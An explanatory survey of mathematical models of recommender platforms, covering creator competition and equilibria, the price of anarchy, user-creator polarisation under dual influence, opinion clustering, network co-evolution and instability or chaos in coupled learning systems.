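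If the two users' tastes overlap, a blend serves both more easily and the threshold rises. Jagadeesan and colleagues prove that, for two equally large groups whose embeddings are at an angle θ, and with ordinary Euclidean length as the measure of quality, the threshold is

β* = 2 / (1 − cos θ)

The threshold is 2 at 90 degrees, 4 at 60 degrees and about 15 at 30 degrees, regardless of the number of creators. On MovieLens data, estimates of the threshold generally fell as the embedding gained dimensions, so a platform may encourage specialisation simply by using a more detailed model of its users.

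When all creators make the same genre, it is the one that maximises the product of all users' values. The product is zero if any one value is zero, so this genre gives every user some value. The sports videos in the 70/30 game did not, because creators there could not blend topics.

Above the threshold, two groups of users and a finite number of creators lead to infinitely many genres, rather than one for each group. For two creators and the sport and travel users, Jagadeesan and colleagues find an equilibrium in which creators pick at random from every possible blend. Every blend costs 2/β to make and wins one user on average, so a creator's average profit is 1 − 2/β, which is half its revenue when β = 4.

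In a single-genre equilibrium, profit is always zero because creators compete by improving quality until no profit is left. Specialised creators compete less directly, so they can spend less on quality and make a profit. That profit shrinks as more creators join, because they share a fixed number of users. Users get content closer to their tastes, but it may be less well made, and Jagadeesan and colleagues leave open whether users gain overall.

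### How much users lose

Economists measure the damage from this competition with the price of anarchy, which is the best possible total benefit to users divided by the worst total that competition can produce. In the 70/30 game it is 100/70, or 1.43. In the game with ten hobbies it is 95/50, or 1.9. The best total there is 95 because ten creators could have served the sports fans and nine of the hobbies.

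Ben-Porat and Tennenholtz, in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Recommendation Systems with Strategic Content Providers* (2018), studied creators who choose from a fixed list of items. If the recommender always shows the best match, a pure equilibrium may not exist. In an early attempt to improve stability, they proposed the Shapley mediator, a recommendation rule named after a formula from game theory for dividing a joint gain.

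Suppose the Shapley mediator is choosing between two items that fit a user's tastes by 0.8 and 0.4. Both items reach 0.4, so they split that part equally, and each gets a 0.2 probability of being shown. Only the better item reaches 0.8, so it also gets the remaining 0.4. The user therefore sees the better item with probability 0.6, the worse one with probability 0.2, and neither with probability 0.2. Under this rule, a slight improvement no longer wins a whole audience, and creators who keep switching to their best available item reach a pure equilibrium. But the user in this example misses the better item 40% of the time. Yao, Li and colleagues (2023) point out in *How Bad is Top-K Recommendation under Competing Content Creators?* that, in general, users' losses under the Shapley mediator have no upper limit.

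Yao and colleagues reach a more cheerful result for ordinary recommenders. In their model, the platform shows each user the K best matches. The user picks one according to how well it fits plus a random element, such as mood, that the recommender can't predict. Creators earn in proportion to how much users enjoy their content. The price of anarchy is then always below 2, so users get more than half of the best possible benefit. When K and the amount of randomness r are both large, the limit is about

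1 + 1 / ((1 + r)·log K)

Longer lists help because users can choose for themselves when the prediction is slightly wrong, but the benefit grows slowly. With r = 0.1, the full formula limits the loss to at most 50% with one recommendation, 46% with five and 35% with a hundred. In simulated games with five creators, the worst loss Yao and colleagues found fell from 42% with one recommendation to 30% with five.

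The guarantee fails if creators are paid per view. Suppose 100 casual users watch only casual videos and get 0.01 units of enjoyment each, while 10 enthusiasts watch only a documentary that one creator can make and get 1 unit each. A second creator makes casual videos. If the first creator also makes casual videos, she gets 50 views, compared with 10 for the documentary. She therefore makes casual videos when paid per view, and users' total enjoyment is 1 unit instead of 11. If she were paid by enjoyment, she would earn 0.5 from casual videos and 10 from the documentary, so she would make the documentary. With more extreme numbers, the loss from paying per view can be arbitrarily large.

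Platforms can't observe enjoyment, so they reward engagement as a proxy for it. Yao and colleagues' theorem assumes that the two match, but clickbait is an obvious exception. Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier modeled this problem in 2024, and Acharya and colleagues describe it as a trade-off between making good content and gaming the recommender. Suppose a better script adds three minutes to a video's average watch time, and a misleading title adds two minutes for almost no work. A creator who wants watch time has reason to do both. The videos with the most engagement could then be both better made and more misleading than the rest, and their watch times wouldn't show how much came from the script.

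### How much creators make

In the models so far, each creator either produces one item or divides a fixed amount of effort. *Unveiling User Satisfaction and Creator Productivity Trade-Offs in Recommendation Platforms* (Yao, Liao and colleagues, 2024) models creators who stick to what they are good at and choose only how much of it to produce. Producing more is costly. Each user brings one unit of traffic, and a creator's share of it grows with the creator's output and with how well that output matches the user.

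The paper's main finding is that more accurate matching pleases users in the short term but reduces output. To see why, suppose the model has two creators and two users. Each user likes one creator's work (a match of 1) and is indifferent to the other's (a match of 0), and each unit of output takes effort equal in value to one unit of traffic. The equilibrium is as follows.

| Precision of matching | Chance that a user sees the preferred creator | Total output |
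|---|---|---|
| 0 (ignores taste) | 50% | 1.00 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.42 |
| 4 | 98% | 0.07 |

When a recommender ignores taste, either of two creators can take traffic from the other by making more videos. When it matches tastes precisely, each creator is almost certain to keep one user, and making more or fewer videos barely changes that audience. A platform that measured only how well its recommendations matched users' tastes would see steady improvement while its supply of new videos dwindled.

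Lower precision is the same as a higher temperature, so it also means more exploration. In exposure games, more exploration leads creators to make similar things, while in this model it leads them to make more. Neither model covers both what creators make and how much they make. A platform that explores more to get more videos may therefore get more videos of the same kind.

In a related 2024 model by Yao and other co-authors, human creators compete with generative AI. The model examines the effect on total output but doesn't compare recommendation algorithms. Suppose, with the same kind of payoff, that two people compete for one unit of traffic, each unit of output costs them 1, and users like both equally. Each person produces 0.25, for a total of 0.5. Now add a program whose output users like just as much but which costs only 0.1 per unit. Total output rises to 0.95, the program takes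 90% of the traffic, and the two people together produce only 0.09. This assumes the program's output stays just as good when people produce very little, which may be wrong if the program depends on new human work for training.

Because creators respond to attention, a platform can use it to reward them for producing content. *Algorithmic Attention and Content Creation on Social Media Platforms* (Chen, Li and Preuss, 2026) works out the best algorithm for a platform funded by advertising. The algorithm sometimes recommends content that isn't worth the viewer's time, because the exposure encourages the creator to produce more, and more content attracts more viewers. It does this even when the platform knows exactly what viewers like, so a bad recommendation may be deliberate. In the model, exposure has what the paper calls an "attention cliff", and as creators' ability rises, their audience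 spreads from their own category to others.

### Whether creators find the equilibrium

In an equilibrium, creators have no reason to change what they produce. Whether they reach one depends on what they know, and the models differ a good deal in what they assume creators know.

| Model | What creators choose | What they know or can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Ben-Porat and Tennenholtz | An item from a fixed list | Their exact payoff from each item |
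| Hron and colleagues | Any mixture of content | All users' tastes, the recommender's rule and rivals' content |
| Jagadeesan and colleagues | Genre and quality | Users' tastes, costs and the odds of each choice by rivals, but not the actual choices |
| Yao and colleagues, on top-K lists | Type of content | How well their past choices did |
| Yao and colleagues, on output | Amount of content | Possibly only how well their past choices did |
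| Acharya and colleagues | Any mixture of content | Their exact payoff from each option, given rivals' content |

Hron and colleagues admit that their least realistic assumption is probably that creators have full control over an embedding. They defend their other assumptions as an approximation for the most popular YouTube creators, who have detailed statistics on their audiences and can copy what works for others. In a plain-language summary of the paper, also titled *Modeling Content Creator Incentives on Algorithm-Curated Platforms*, Hron (2023) adds that researchers can rarely test such models because companies keep their platforms' data private.

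The result on top-K lists requires only that creators learn well enough for their average payoff over time to be no worse than the best single choice would have given them in hindsight, which is a weaker condition. Their choices don't have to settle, because the welfare guarantee applies to the average over time. The model of output has a single pure equilibrium, and several simple learning rules lead to it, including some that use only a creator's own past payoffs.

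The evidence is more mixed when creators choose what to make. Acharya and colleagues model creators who are rewarded for engagement, defined as the chance that a user sees an item multiplied by how well it matches the user. A better match raises both factors, so creators do better by putting all their effort into one feature of the embedding than by spreading it over several. Acharya and colleagues prove that, under fairly mild conditions, creators do this in any equilibrium. Each creator therefore has only a few options to consider, and the researchers simulated creators who take turns picking the best one.

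They ran 360 such games on MovieLens data, with between 2 and 100 creators. The table shows how many reached an equilibrium within the simulation's time limit.

| How the recommender chooses | Games that settled, out of 360 |
|---|---|
| Softmax over all creators, temperature 0.1 or higher | 360 |
| Softmax over all creators, temperature 0.01 | 342 |
| Best match only | 269 |
| Softmax over the 20 best matches, temperature 0.1 | 182 |
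| Softmax over the 10 best matches, temperature 0.1 | 147 |

So equilibrium is a good prediction when every creator has some chance of reaching every user. Real recommenders cut the field to a shortlist before ranking it, so the last two rows are more relevant, and most games in those rows didn't settle. A creator just outside a user's shortlist gets nothing from that user, so a small change by one creator can make another's audience appear or vanish. Acharya and colleagues also found that lower temperatures gave users and creators higher payoffs, so creators may keep changing what they make under the rules that match users best.

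Even these simulated creators know more than most real ones, because they can compare all their options before choosing. Yao, Liao and colleagues (2024) argue in *User Welfare Optimization in Recommender Systems with Competing Content Creators* that creators build on what they already do and see only how their own content performs. In the paper's simulations, creators try a small change in a random direction and keep it if their results improve.

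The test case has five creators and five users, with one user in the middle of a map and four around it. In the only pure equilibrium, each creator serves a different user, which is also the best outcome for users. The creators started at random places between the middle user and one of the outer ones. Two of them ended up competing for the middle user, two others took an outer user each, and the fifth served neither of the two remaining users. Creators who search by making small changes stop when no small change would help, even if there is an unserved audience further away, because that audience doesn't show up in their statistics. The platform has data on that audience, and Yao and colleagues propose that it adjust rewards or recommendations to point creators towards it.

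## What happens when users and creators adapt at the same time

The models in the last two sections each held one side fixed, but on a real platform both can change. Suppose Alice likes one creator's films and the recommender keeps showing them to her. If only her taste or only the films change, the one that changes ends up matching the other. If both change, they meet in between, and if her taste changes twice as fast as the films, it covers about two thirds of the distance. The meeting point depends on both speeds, so a model of only one side can't predict it.

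Broader conclusions may not carry over either. Dean and Morgenstern's method for holding a user's preferences steady mixes items whose effects cancel out, so it needs a varied catalogue. If creators all drift towards the same audience, that variety disappears. Creators in an exposure game may settle near clusters of users, but what they make may then move those clusters.

Until about 2024, researchers mostly studied the two sides separately. *User-Creator Feature Polarization in Recommender Systems with Dual Influence* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2024) compares eleven earlier models, of which three let users change, eight let creators change, and none does both. All three user models describe change over time, while half of the creator models solve for an equilibrium. Dean and colleagues also found that most simulators used to train recommenders treated the available content as fixed.

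### A model in which both sides move

Lin and colleagues use the term "dual influence" for the case in which recommendations change both users and creators. Their model has m users and n creators, each represented by an embedding of length 1. It runs in rounds, each with three steps.

First, the recommender uses the softmax rule from the exposure game to pick one creator for each user. Lin and colleagues write β for 1 divided by the temperature, so the recommender matches users to creators closely when β is high and picks uniformly at random when β = 0.

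Next, each user j, with embedding u_j, moves in response to the creator i they saw, with embedding v_i:

new u_j = u_j + η_u·f(v_i, u_j)·v_i, rescaled to length 1

At the same time, each creator moves in response to the users who saw their work:

new v_i = v_i + η_c·(average of g(u_j, v_i)·u_j over those users), rescaled to length 1

The update rates η_u and η_c lie between 0 and 1. The functions f and g have the same sign as the inner product of user and creator. A user therefore moves towards content they like and away from content they dislike, which is biased assimilation again. A creator moves towards users who like the work and away from users who don't. The size of f is at most 1, and it is at least some positive number L_f unless the inner product is zero. In the theorem, g is +1 for a like and −1 for a dislike. A creator whom nobody sees does not move.

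One round can be worked out by hand. On the film axes from the first section, the first coordinate is positive for romance and negative for horror, and the second is positive for drama and negative for comedy. Alice is at (0.8, 0.6). Bruno, who likes horror and drama, is at (−0.6, 0.8). Their inner product is 0, so their tastes are unrelated overall. One creator makes pure romance, at (1, 0), and another makes pure drama, at (0, 1). Let β = 1, η_u = 0.4 and η_c = 0.2, and let f, like g, be either +1 or −1.

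Alice's scores for the two creators are 0.8 and 0.6, so she sees the romance with probability 0.55. Bruno's are −0.6 and 0.8, so he sees it with probability 0.20. Suppose both see it. Alice likes it and moves to (0.8, 0.6) + 0.4 × (1, 0) = (1.2, 0.6), which rescales to (0.89, 0.45). Bruno dislikes it and moves to (−0.6, 0.8) − 0.4 × (1, 0) = (−1.0, 0.8), which rescales to (−0.78, 0.62). The romance creator moves toward Alice's original position and away from Bruno's. The average of Alice's position, (0.8, 0.6), and the negative of Bruno's, (0.6, −0.8), is (0.7, −0.1). Adding a fifth of that to (1, 0) gives (1.14, −0.02), which rescales to (1.00, −0.02).

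The table compares this round with one in which each user sees the better match.

| | Start | Both see the romance | Each sees the better match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | (0.80, 0.60) | (0.89, 0.45) | (0.89, 0.45) |
| Bruno | (−0.60, 0.80) | (−0.78, 0.62) | (−0.45, 0.89) |
| Romance creator | (1, 0) | (1.00, −0.02) | (0.99, 0.10) |
| Drama creator | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (−0.10, 0.99) |
| Inner product of Alice and Bruno | 0 | −0.42 | 0 |
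| Probability of this round | | 11% | 44% |

The angle between the two users widens from 90 to 115 degrees when both see the romance, but stays at 90 when each sees the better match. In this example, the bad recommendation to Bruno widens the angle, and closer matching makes that recommendation rarer. At β = 5, the chance that both users see the romance falls from 11% to about 1 in 1,500.

### Why everyone ends up in at most two groups

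Lin and colleagues define consensus as a state in which all users and creators are within a small distance R of a single point. In bi-polarisation, everyone is within R of either a point c or its exact opposite, −c. Consensus is the special case of bi-polarisation in which one of the two groups is empty.

The theorem requires that every creator has at least a fixed probability p₀ > 0 of reaching every user in every round, that users do not move too fast (η_u < 1/2), and that creators move more slowly still (η_c ≤ η_u·L_f/2). Under these conditions, the system eventually reaches consensus or bi-polarisation from almost any starting point, for any R, however small. This holds for any number of users, creators and dimensions, so even a platform that starts with a hundred distinct genres ends up with one or two.

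The three-part proof treats the platform as an absorbing Markov chain, a random process with states it can enter but never leave.

1. A polarised state is permanent. If everyone is near c or −c, users near c move towards creators near c and away from creators near −c, and both movements keep them near c. The same goes for creators.
2. From almost any state, some finite sequence of recommendations leads to a polarised one. With one creator, showing that creator to everybody is enough. With more, the sequence first gathers all users and all but one of the creators. It then repeatedly shows the remaining creator to a single user, who draws that creator towards a group, and gathers everyone else again.
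3. If the sequence takes T rounds, the recommender produces it by chance with probability at least p₀^(mT), because each round involves m recommendations. The chance of still not having polarised after K such attempts is at most (1 − p₀^(mT))^K, which shrinks to zero as K grows.

The last part resembles the argument that a monkey at a typewriter will eventually produce *Hamlet*, and it gives about as little indication of how long that takes. Under softmax, the guaranteed minimum is p₀ = e^(−2β)/n. With 100 creators and β = 5, that is about 4.5 in 10 million. If there were also 100 users and the required sequence took only one round, the guaranteed chance per attempt would be about 1 in 10^634. The real wait could be far shorter, because many other sequences also lead to polarisation, but Lin and colleagues leave the rate of convergence open.

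The proof gives a useful upper bound on the time when there is only one creator. If 100 users see that creator in every round, with η_u = 0.1 and L_f = 1, every user is within 0.1 of the creator or the creator's opposite after at most about 264 rounds. Competition between creators makes this time hard to bound.

### Why random exploration can backfire

Platforms often show some content at random to learn about users or to widen what they see. Lin and colleagues mention Yahoo and Kuaishou, a Chinese video app, as examples. Random traffic gives every creator a positive chance of reaching every user, which is what the theorem requires. In this model, random traffic therefore guarantees that variety eventually disappears, even when it is meant to add variety. Re-ranking each user's list to make it more varied doesn't prevent this as long as every creator can still reach every user.

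Random recommendations also give creators overlapping audiences. When those audiences are much alike, creators receive similar feedback and move in similar directions. Heavy exploration had the same effect in Hron and colleagues' exposure game, for a different reason.

Top-k truncation, which limits each user to a shortlist of the k best-matching creators, has the opposite effect. Lin and colleagues prove that with n creators, there are stable states with n/k clusters, rounded down. One can build such a state by placing k creators and some users in each of several tight, well-separated groups. Each user's k best matches are the creators in the same group, so users see nothing from outside their group and the groups never merge. With 50 creators and a shortlist of five, there can be ten groups.

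This result shows that such states last once they exist, but not that a platform will reach them. Under another rule in the same paper, the recommender never shows users content they dislike. Stable states with d + 1 clusters exist under this rule, where d is the number of dimensions, but in simulations where the recommender chose randomly among the remaining creators, the system nearly always collapsed into a single cluster.

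### What the simulations found

Lin and colleagues simulated 50 creators and 100 users in ten dimensions for 1,000 rounds, and repeated this 100 times from random starting points. Both update rates were 0.1, and f was the inner product, as in Dean and Morgenstern's rule. These choices violate the theorem's conditions on f and the update rates, but without truncation the system still moved towards polarisation in nearly all runs.

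Polarisation here is the average absolute value of the inner product between creators. It is 1 when all creators are identical or exactly opposed, and about 0.27 when they point in random directions in ten dimensions. Variety within a feed is the variance of the content that a user is likely to see. The table gives the results for β = 1.

| Creators on each user's shortlist | Polarisation | Variety within a feed |
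|---|---|---|
| All 50 | 1.00 | 0.42 |
| 25 | 0.91 | 0.03 |
| 20 | 0.68 | 0.00 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| 5 | 0.35 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.00 |

With a shortlist of one, creators ended up as spread out as random directions would be, so truncation seems to preserve the initial variety rather than add to it. A shortlist of half the creators barely helped.

With short lists, the platform as a whole offers many kinds of content, but each user sees only one of them, as the last column shows. Without truncation, feeds stay more varied only because users still see content from the opposing group, about 12% of the time if the groups are equal in size. Whether truncation is an improvement depends on whether variety matters more across the platform or within each person's feed. Lin and colleagues describe this as a trade-off that needs more study.

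A repeat of the test used embeddings trained on MovieLens ratings, with 2,000 users, 2,000 creators and 16 dimensions. At β = 1, polarisation was 1.00 with no truncation, 0.90 with a shortlist of 1,000, 0.41 with 500, 0.27 with 100 and 0.20 with 10. Random directions in 16 dimensions also give about 0.20. The ratings determine only where the simulation starts. The rules for how users and creators then move are the same assumptions as before, so this is not evidence that real film viewers behave this way.

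Closer matching without truncation slowed polarisation on both datasets but didn't stop it. In the ten-dimensional simulation, raising β from 1 to 3 reduced the final polarisation figure from 1.00 to 0.91. Faster updates by either users or creators made polarisation worse.

The MovieLens runs also show that a common measure of diversity can be misleading. The average distance between creators is about 1.4 for random directions, 0 for consensus and 1 for two equal, opposed groups. Lin and colleagues tested a recommender that rewards varied lists, and found that a stronger reward increased both the average distance between creators and polarisation, probably because it produced two groups of more equal size. A platform that tracked only the average distance would conclude that its policy was working.

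### How much depends on the assumptions

The theorem applies even if p₀ is one in a billion, but not if it is zero, a difference a platform would hardly notice. Short lists therefore offer less protection against polarisation than they seem to if the platform also shows new items to random users. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that such a "cold start" can restore the theorem's conditions if creators publish new items in every round. Polarisation is then certain in the long run, but with very little random traffic it might take longer than the platform will exist. The simulations are a better guide to what happens within a given time, although the length of a round isn't specified and could be an hour or a month.

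The result depends largely on the assumption that disliked content always repels users. If Bruno had moved towards the romance instead of away from it, he would have ended the round at (−0.24, 0.97), and his inner product with Alice would have been 0.22 instead of −0.42. The same recommendation would have brought them closer together. The partisan reading habits that Stray and colleagues describe are hard to reconcile with simple repulsion.

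Removing repulsion doesn't necessarily make the model more diverse. Under the rule that never shows users content they dislike, there is no repulsion, and everyone tends to end up in one group. Attraction on both sides explains why there are so few groups, and repulsion seems to explain why there are two rather than one.

The model also lets recommendations change every part of a user's embedding. In a variant, Lin and colleagues froze some of the numbers in each embedding to represent traits that recommendations can't change, such as age. The more numbers they froze, the less the system polarised. They suggest that fixed traits are one reason real platforms are less polarised than the theorem predicts.

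Creators in this model respond only to the average reaction of their existing audience, so an audience of one affects a creator as much as an audience of a million. Unlike creators in an exposure game, they don't look for a larger or unserved audience. A creator who noticed a neglected group early on might move towards it and slow the collapse, but once everyone is in one or two groups, no neglected group remains.

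In the model, nobody joins or leaves, and everyone is equally active. The proof depends on the fixed population, because a polarised state is permanent only if no newcomers arrive with different tastes or ideas. New creators might slow polarisation, as new items slowed the drift in Jiang and colleagues' simulations. Lin and colleagues also leave out quality. They note that a well-made cooking video may appeal to gamers and pet lovers, which a model based only on style can't represent.

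### When unfamiliar content attracts

*Socially-Aware Recommender Systems Mitigate Opinion Clusterization* (Schüepp, Dörfler and colleagues, 2026) also lets both users and creators change their opinions, but assumes a different reaction to content. Users and creators hold opinions between −1 and 1 on several topics. A user's next opinion is a weighted average of their initial opinion, their current opinion, the opinions of the people they follow and the opinion of the creator they have just seen. A creator's next opinion is a weighted average of their initial opinion, their current opinion and their audience's opinions. No opinion pushes anyone away from it, and people's initial opinions keep pulling them back.

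Suppose a user with an initial opinion of 0.8 always sees the same creator, who starts at 0 and has no other audience. Each gives weight 0.25 to their own initial opinion and 0.375 to each of the two current opinions. The user settles at 0.5 and the creator at 0.3, so a quarter of the original gap remains permanently. Under Lin and colleagues' rules, by contrast, a user and a creator who like each other keep approaching each other until no gap is left.

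The proposed recommender averages the opinions of everyone within d steps of the user in the social network, including the user, then shortlists the k creators closest to that average. At d = 0, this is ordinary matching to the user's own opinion. In a simulation with 600 users, 50 creators and a shortlist of five, users formed distinct clusters around creators at d = 0. At d = 6, they clustered less but were much less satisfied, while d = 3 achieved most of the reduction in clustering with only a small loss of satisfaction. The contrast between d = 0 and d = 3 was similar on a real Facebook network of 4,039 people, but the opinions were synthetic.

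Schüepp and colleagues prove that opinions reach a steady state if each creator's audience never changes. They also prove that matching users to the nearest creator keeps audiences fixed, but only if creators never change their opinions and users have no social ties. The results for creators adapting while audiences shift therefore rest on simulation. The finding that wider recommendations reduce satisfaction follows from defining satisfaction as closeness between a user's opinion and the content.

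In both papers, shorter recommendation lists lead to more clusters, but the papers seem to disagree about whether this is good. Lin and colleagues count it as a gain in diversity, and Schüepp and colleagues count it as a harm. Lin and colleagues' 2024 measure penalises creators for being identical or opposed, so ten tight groups spread in different directions score well. The same groups score badly on Schüepp and colleagues' 2026 measure, which penalises users for belonging to clearly separate groups. Complete agreement gets the worst possible score on the 2024 measure, while the 2026 measure is designed to favour opinions that don't split into groups.

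Schüepp and colleagues and Lin and colleagues disagree about what would happen if a platform recommended content further from a user's taste. In Schüepp and colleagues' model, users move towards such content, so it brings groups together, whereas in Lin and colleagues' model, users move away from it if they dislike it, so it can drive groups apart. A platform would need to know which reaction is more common among its users before deciding whether to recommend it.

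### When the network changes too

Both models hold fixed whom people follow, which recommendations also affect. *A Simulation Framework for Studying Recommendation-Network Co-evolution in Social Platforms* (Koley and Digrajkar, 2025) simulates a network in which the same people post and read. Recommendations affect what people see, which affects whom they follow, and the recommender retrains on the new network every five steps. The update rules change people's follow links and satisfaction but not their tastes, so this isn't dual influence in Lin and colleagues' sense.

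Koley and Digrajkar's main finding concerns when the recommender is switched on. In 50-step simulations of 100 people, they started it at either step 10 or step 40. Transitivity, which measures how often two contacts of the same person are also linked to each other, was 0.27 with the early start and 0.24 with the late one. The late start also gave 9% more diverse content, while engagement differed by less than 8%. They argue that people who have time to form links on their own make connections between groups, and that these connections last after recommendations begin.

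The effect shrank from 10% with 100 people to 6% with 5,000, and at 10,000 it was 5% and no longer statistically significant. The late start had only 10 steps with recommendations, while the early start had 40. The researchers attribute 15% of the effect to this difference and 58% to the early bridges. But in longer runs, the network took about 80 steps to settle, so the 50-step experiments can't show whether the effect lasts. In Lin and colleagues' model, by contrast, the starting point affects which groups form but can't prevent polarisation.

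Changing the amount of exploration altered the results by only 2–3%, which seems to contradict both of the other models. But the experiment tested a narrow range. In Lin and colleagues' terms, β ran from 0.1 to 0.3, so a perfect match was at most 1.35 times as likely to be chosen as an unrelated item. Every setting was close to random choice, so the experiment provides little evidence about what happens when a platform moves from close matching to broad exploration.

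| | Lin and colleagues | Schüepp and colleagues | Koley and Digrajkar |
|---|---|---|---|
| What changes | Users' tastes and creators' content | Users' and creators' opinions | Follow links and satisfaction |
| Effect of a poor match | Pushes the user away if disliked | Pulls the user closer | Lowers satisfaction |
| Pull towards the starting point | None in the main model | Permanent | Tastes have no update rule |
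| Outcome treated as harmful | One group or two opposed groups | Clearly separate groups | Tight local clusters and narrow content |
| Effect of broader recommendations | Faster polarisation | Less clustering, lower satisfaction | Little change over a narrow range |

The network model's results also depend on how strongly users react to poor matches. By default, a poor match lowers satisfaction 1.2 times as much as an equally good match raises it, and the system is stable. When that ratio exceeded 1.8, average satisfaction fell within 100 steps towards 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. Koley and Digrajkar compared their simulated networks with data from the social network Bluesky and found errors of 3–6% on most structural measures, but this doesn't test how strongly real people react to a bad recommendation.

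## Why one part does not predict the path of the whole

In Koley and Digrajkar's simulated network, a stable platform collapsed when users reacted somewhat more strongly to poor matches. The rule for how users react would not have been enough to predict the tipping point, because it also depended on what the recommender sent them.

People who call such a system unpredictable may mean that an accurate description of one part is consistent with very different trajectories of the whole. They may instead mean that small errors grow, so that even a complete description allows only short-term forecasts, or that working out where the system settles takes an impractical amount of computing. Each of these can be true without the others.

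### What one part leaves open

The argument that one part underdetermines the trajectory has four steps.

1. What a part does next depends on its own state and on its input.
2. In a coupled system, some of that input comes from the other parts.
3. The other parts could follow different rules without any change to the rule of the first.
4. If those rules produce a different input, the first part takes a different path.

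The first three steps follow more or less from the definition of a coupled system. The fourth is important only if the other parts change the path substantially, and a small example shows that they can even reverse it.

Let u be how far users are from their normal viewing habits, and c how far creators are from their normal output. Left alone, users keep half of any departure from one step to the next, and creators keep 60%, so each side soon returns to normal. Now link them:

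u(t+1) = 0.5·u(t) + a·c(t)

c(t+1) = b·u(t) + 0.6·c(t)

The number a measures how much extra output draws users in, and b measures how much extra viewing encourages creators. After a few steps, any disturbance shrinks or grows by a nearly constant factor per step. That factor is the largest eigenvalue of the system:

λ = [1.1 + √(0.01 + 4ab)] / 2

When a and b are both positive, λ is below 1 exactly when ab is below 0.2. This limit is (1 − 0.5) × (1 − 0.6), the share of a disturbance that fades per step for users multiplied by the share that fades for creators. At a = b = 0.4, λ is about 0.95 and disturbances fade. At a = b = 0.5, λ is about 1.05 and they grow. The table shows the path of users after a disturbance of size 1.

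| Step | No link | a = b = 0.4 | a = b = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.00 | 0.27 | 0.75 |
| 20 | 0.00 | 0.17 | 1.25 |
| 50 | 0.00 | 0.04 | 5.81 |

All three columns agree at step 1, so a short test on users would not tell them apart. A perfect model of users wouldn't either. If b rises from 0.4 to 0.6 while a stays at 0.4, the users' rule stays the same, but the factor λ goes from 0.95 to 1.04. The users now drift away from normal because of a change in the creators.

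The signs of a and b also matter. If users tire of a topic as creators make more of it, a is negative while b is still positive, and the pair stays stable until the product of a and b reaches −0.7. At a = −0.5 and b = 0.5, a disturbance swings back and forth but loses about a quarter of its size per step.

*Core-halo instability in dynamical systems* proves a more general result for linked systems that follow differential equations. If two systems are stable alone and their internal damping stays fixed, adding more and stronger links eventually makes the pair oscillate more persistently, become unstable, or both. The paper's test for stability is stricter than usual because every small disturbance must shrink immediately, not just eventually. The paper also applies the result to payments between banks, where a sudden drop in transfers among the large banks at the centre can make the network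 unstable even if their links to smaller banks stay the same. A change within one part can also destabilise the example above. If users start to keep 70% of a departure instead of half, the limit on ab falls from 0.2 to 0.12, and links of 0.4 become too strong.

### From two parts to thousands

A platform has far more than two parts. In 1972 the ecologist Robert May asked whether a large system, in which every part is stable alone, stays stable when its parts affect each other at random. Jacquet et al. (2016) give his criterion as

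σ√(SC) < d

S is the number of species, C is the chance that any two of them interact, σ is the standard deviation of the interaction strengths, and d is how strongly each species damps its own disturbances. If d = 1, σ = 0.2 and C = 0.1, the system is stable up to about 250 species. Beyond that, it is almost certainly unstable, even though each species is as stable alone as before and no link is stronger.

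Rainforests and coral reefs persist with many more than 250 species, and Jacquet et al. point out that this conflicts with the theory. One explanation is that real interactions are not random. In *Stability criteria for complex ecosystems*, Allesina and Tang (2012) extended the criterion to particular kinds of relationship. They found that predator-prey links, in which one side gains and the other loses, are stabilising, while links in which both sides gain or both lose are destabilising. Their predator-prey formula, with normally distributed interaction strengths, raises the limit in the example from 250 species to about 1,900. But they also found that giving a predator-prey network a realistic food web structure makes it less likely to be stable.

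When a creator makes more of what her viewers like, and her viewers come to like what she makes, their relationship is of the destabilising kind. This is only an analogy, because the criterion requires numbers for every link and covers only small disturbances around a resting point. It also does not predict where an unstable system goes next. But it does show that a platform is not necessarily stable just because tests found each of its parts to be stable.

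### When small errors grow

Forecasts can fail even when the forecaster knows every rule exactly. Nobody can measure the starting state perfectly, and under some rules the gap between two nearly identical starting states grows, on average, by a constant factor per step. The forecast is then good only until the initial error has grown as large as the range of possible outcomes. Mathematicians call this behaviour chaos when the system stays within bounds and involves no chance.

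Learning can produce chaos in very simple games. Sato, Akiyama and Farmer (2002), in *Chaos in learning a simple two-person game*, studied two players of rock-paper-scissors who each adjust how often they play the three moves, based on how well each move has done. When one player's gain is the other's loss, the learning can be chaotic, and whether the path is simple or complex depends on where the players start. When gains and losses don't cancel, the chaos they found was temporary. The players in these studies remember everything, but *Coupled Replicator Equations* examines learners who gradually forget, and finds repeating cycles as well as chaos.

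To see how common such behaviour is in games other than rock-paper-scissors, Galla and Farmer (2011), in *Complex dynamics in learning complicated games*, generated random two-player games with 50 moves per player. Each player keeps a score for every move. At each step, the old scores shrink by a fraction α, and each move gains what it would have earned against the opponent's current mix of moves. The player then picks moves by the softmax rule, the same formula that sets exposure in Hron and colleagues' model, with an intensity β equivalent to 1 divided by the temperature.

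Whether the players settle on fixed strategies depends on how long their memory is and how opposed their interests are. They settle if the game is close to zero-sum and memory is short. If their payoffs are unrelated and memory is long, their strategies usually follow cycles or chaotic paths, some with so many independent directions of movement that they look like noise. In the most complex case shown, a move could be very likely for a while and then have a probability as low as 10⁻⁷². Galla and Farmer compared their settings with values fitted to people in laboratory games and concluded that real decisions may well fall in or near the chaotic region. However, most of those games had few moves.

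Sanders, Galla and Farmer (2016), in *The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players*, added players. For games with very many moves and unrelated payoffs, they calculate that learning settles on a single fixed point only if

α/β > √(e·(p − 1))

where p is the number of players and e is about 2.72. With two players the ratio has to exceed 1.65, and with 101 players it has to exceed 16.5. So the more players there are, the faster they must forget, or the less sharply they must respond to differences in payoff. The region without a single stable outcome keeps growing as players join. When interests conflict, that region is mostly chaotic. When interests agree, the players do settle, but there are many places where they might, and the starting point affects which one they reach.

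Platforms have many creators, whose interests conflict when they compete for a fixed number of users, but this doesn't mean that every platform is in the chaotic region. The theory covers games with random payoffs and one family of learning rules, and Sanders and colleagues could simulate at most five players, with very few moves each. Games built from a recommender have more structure than games with random payoffs. Acharya and colleagues' simulated games, for example, settled when every creator had a reasonable chance of reaching every user.

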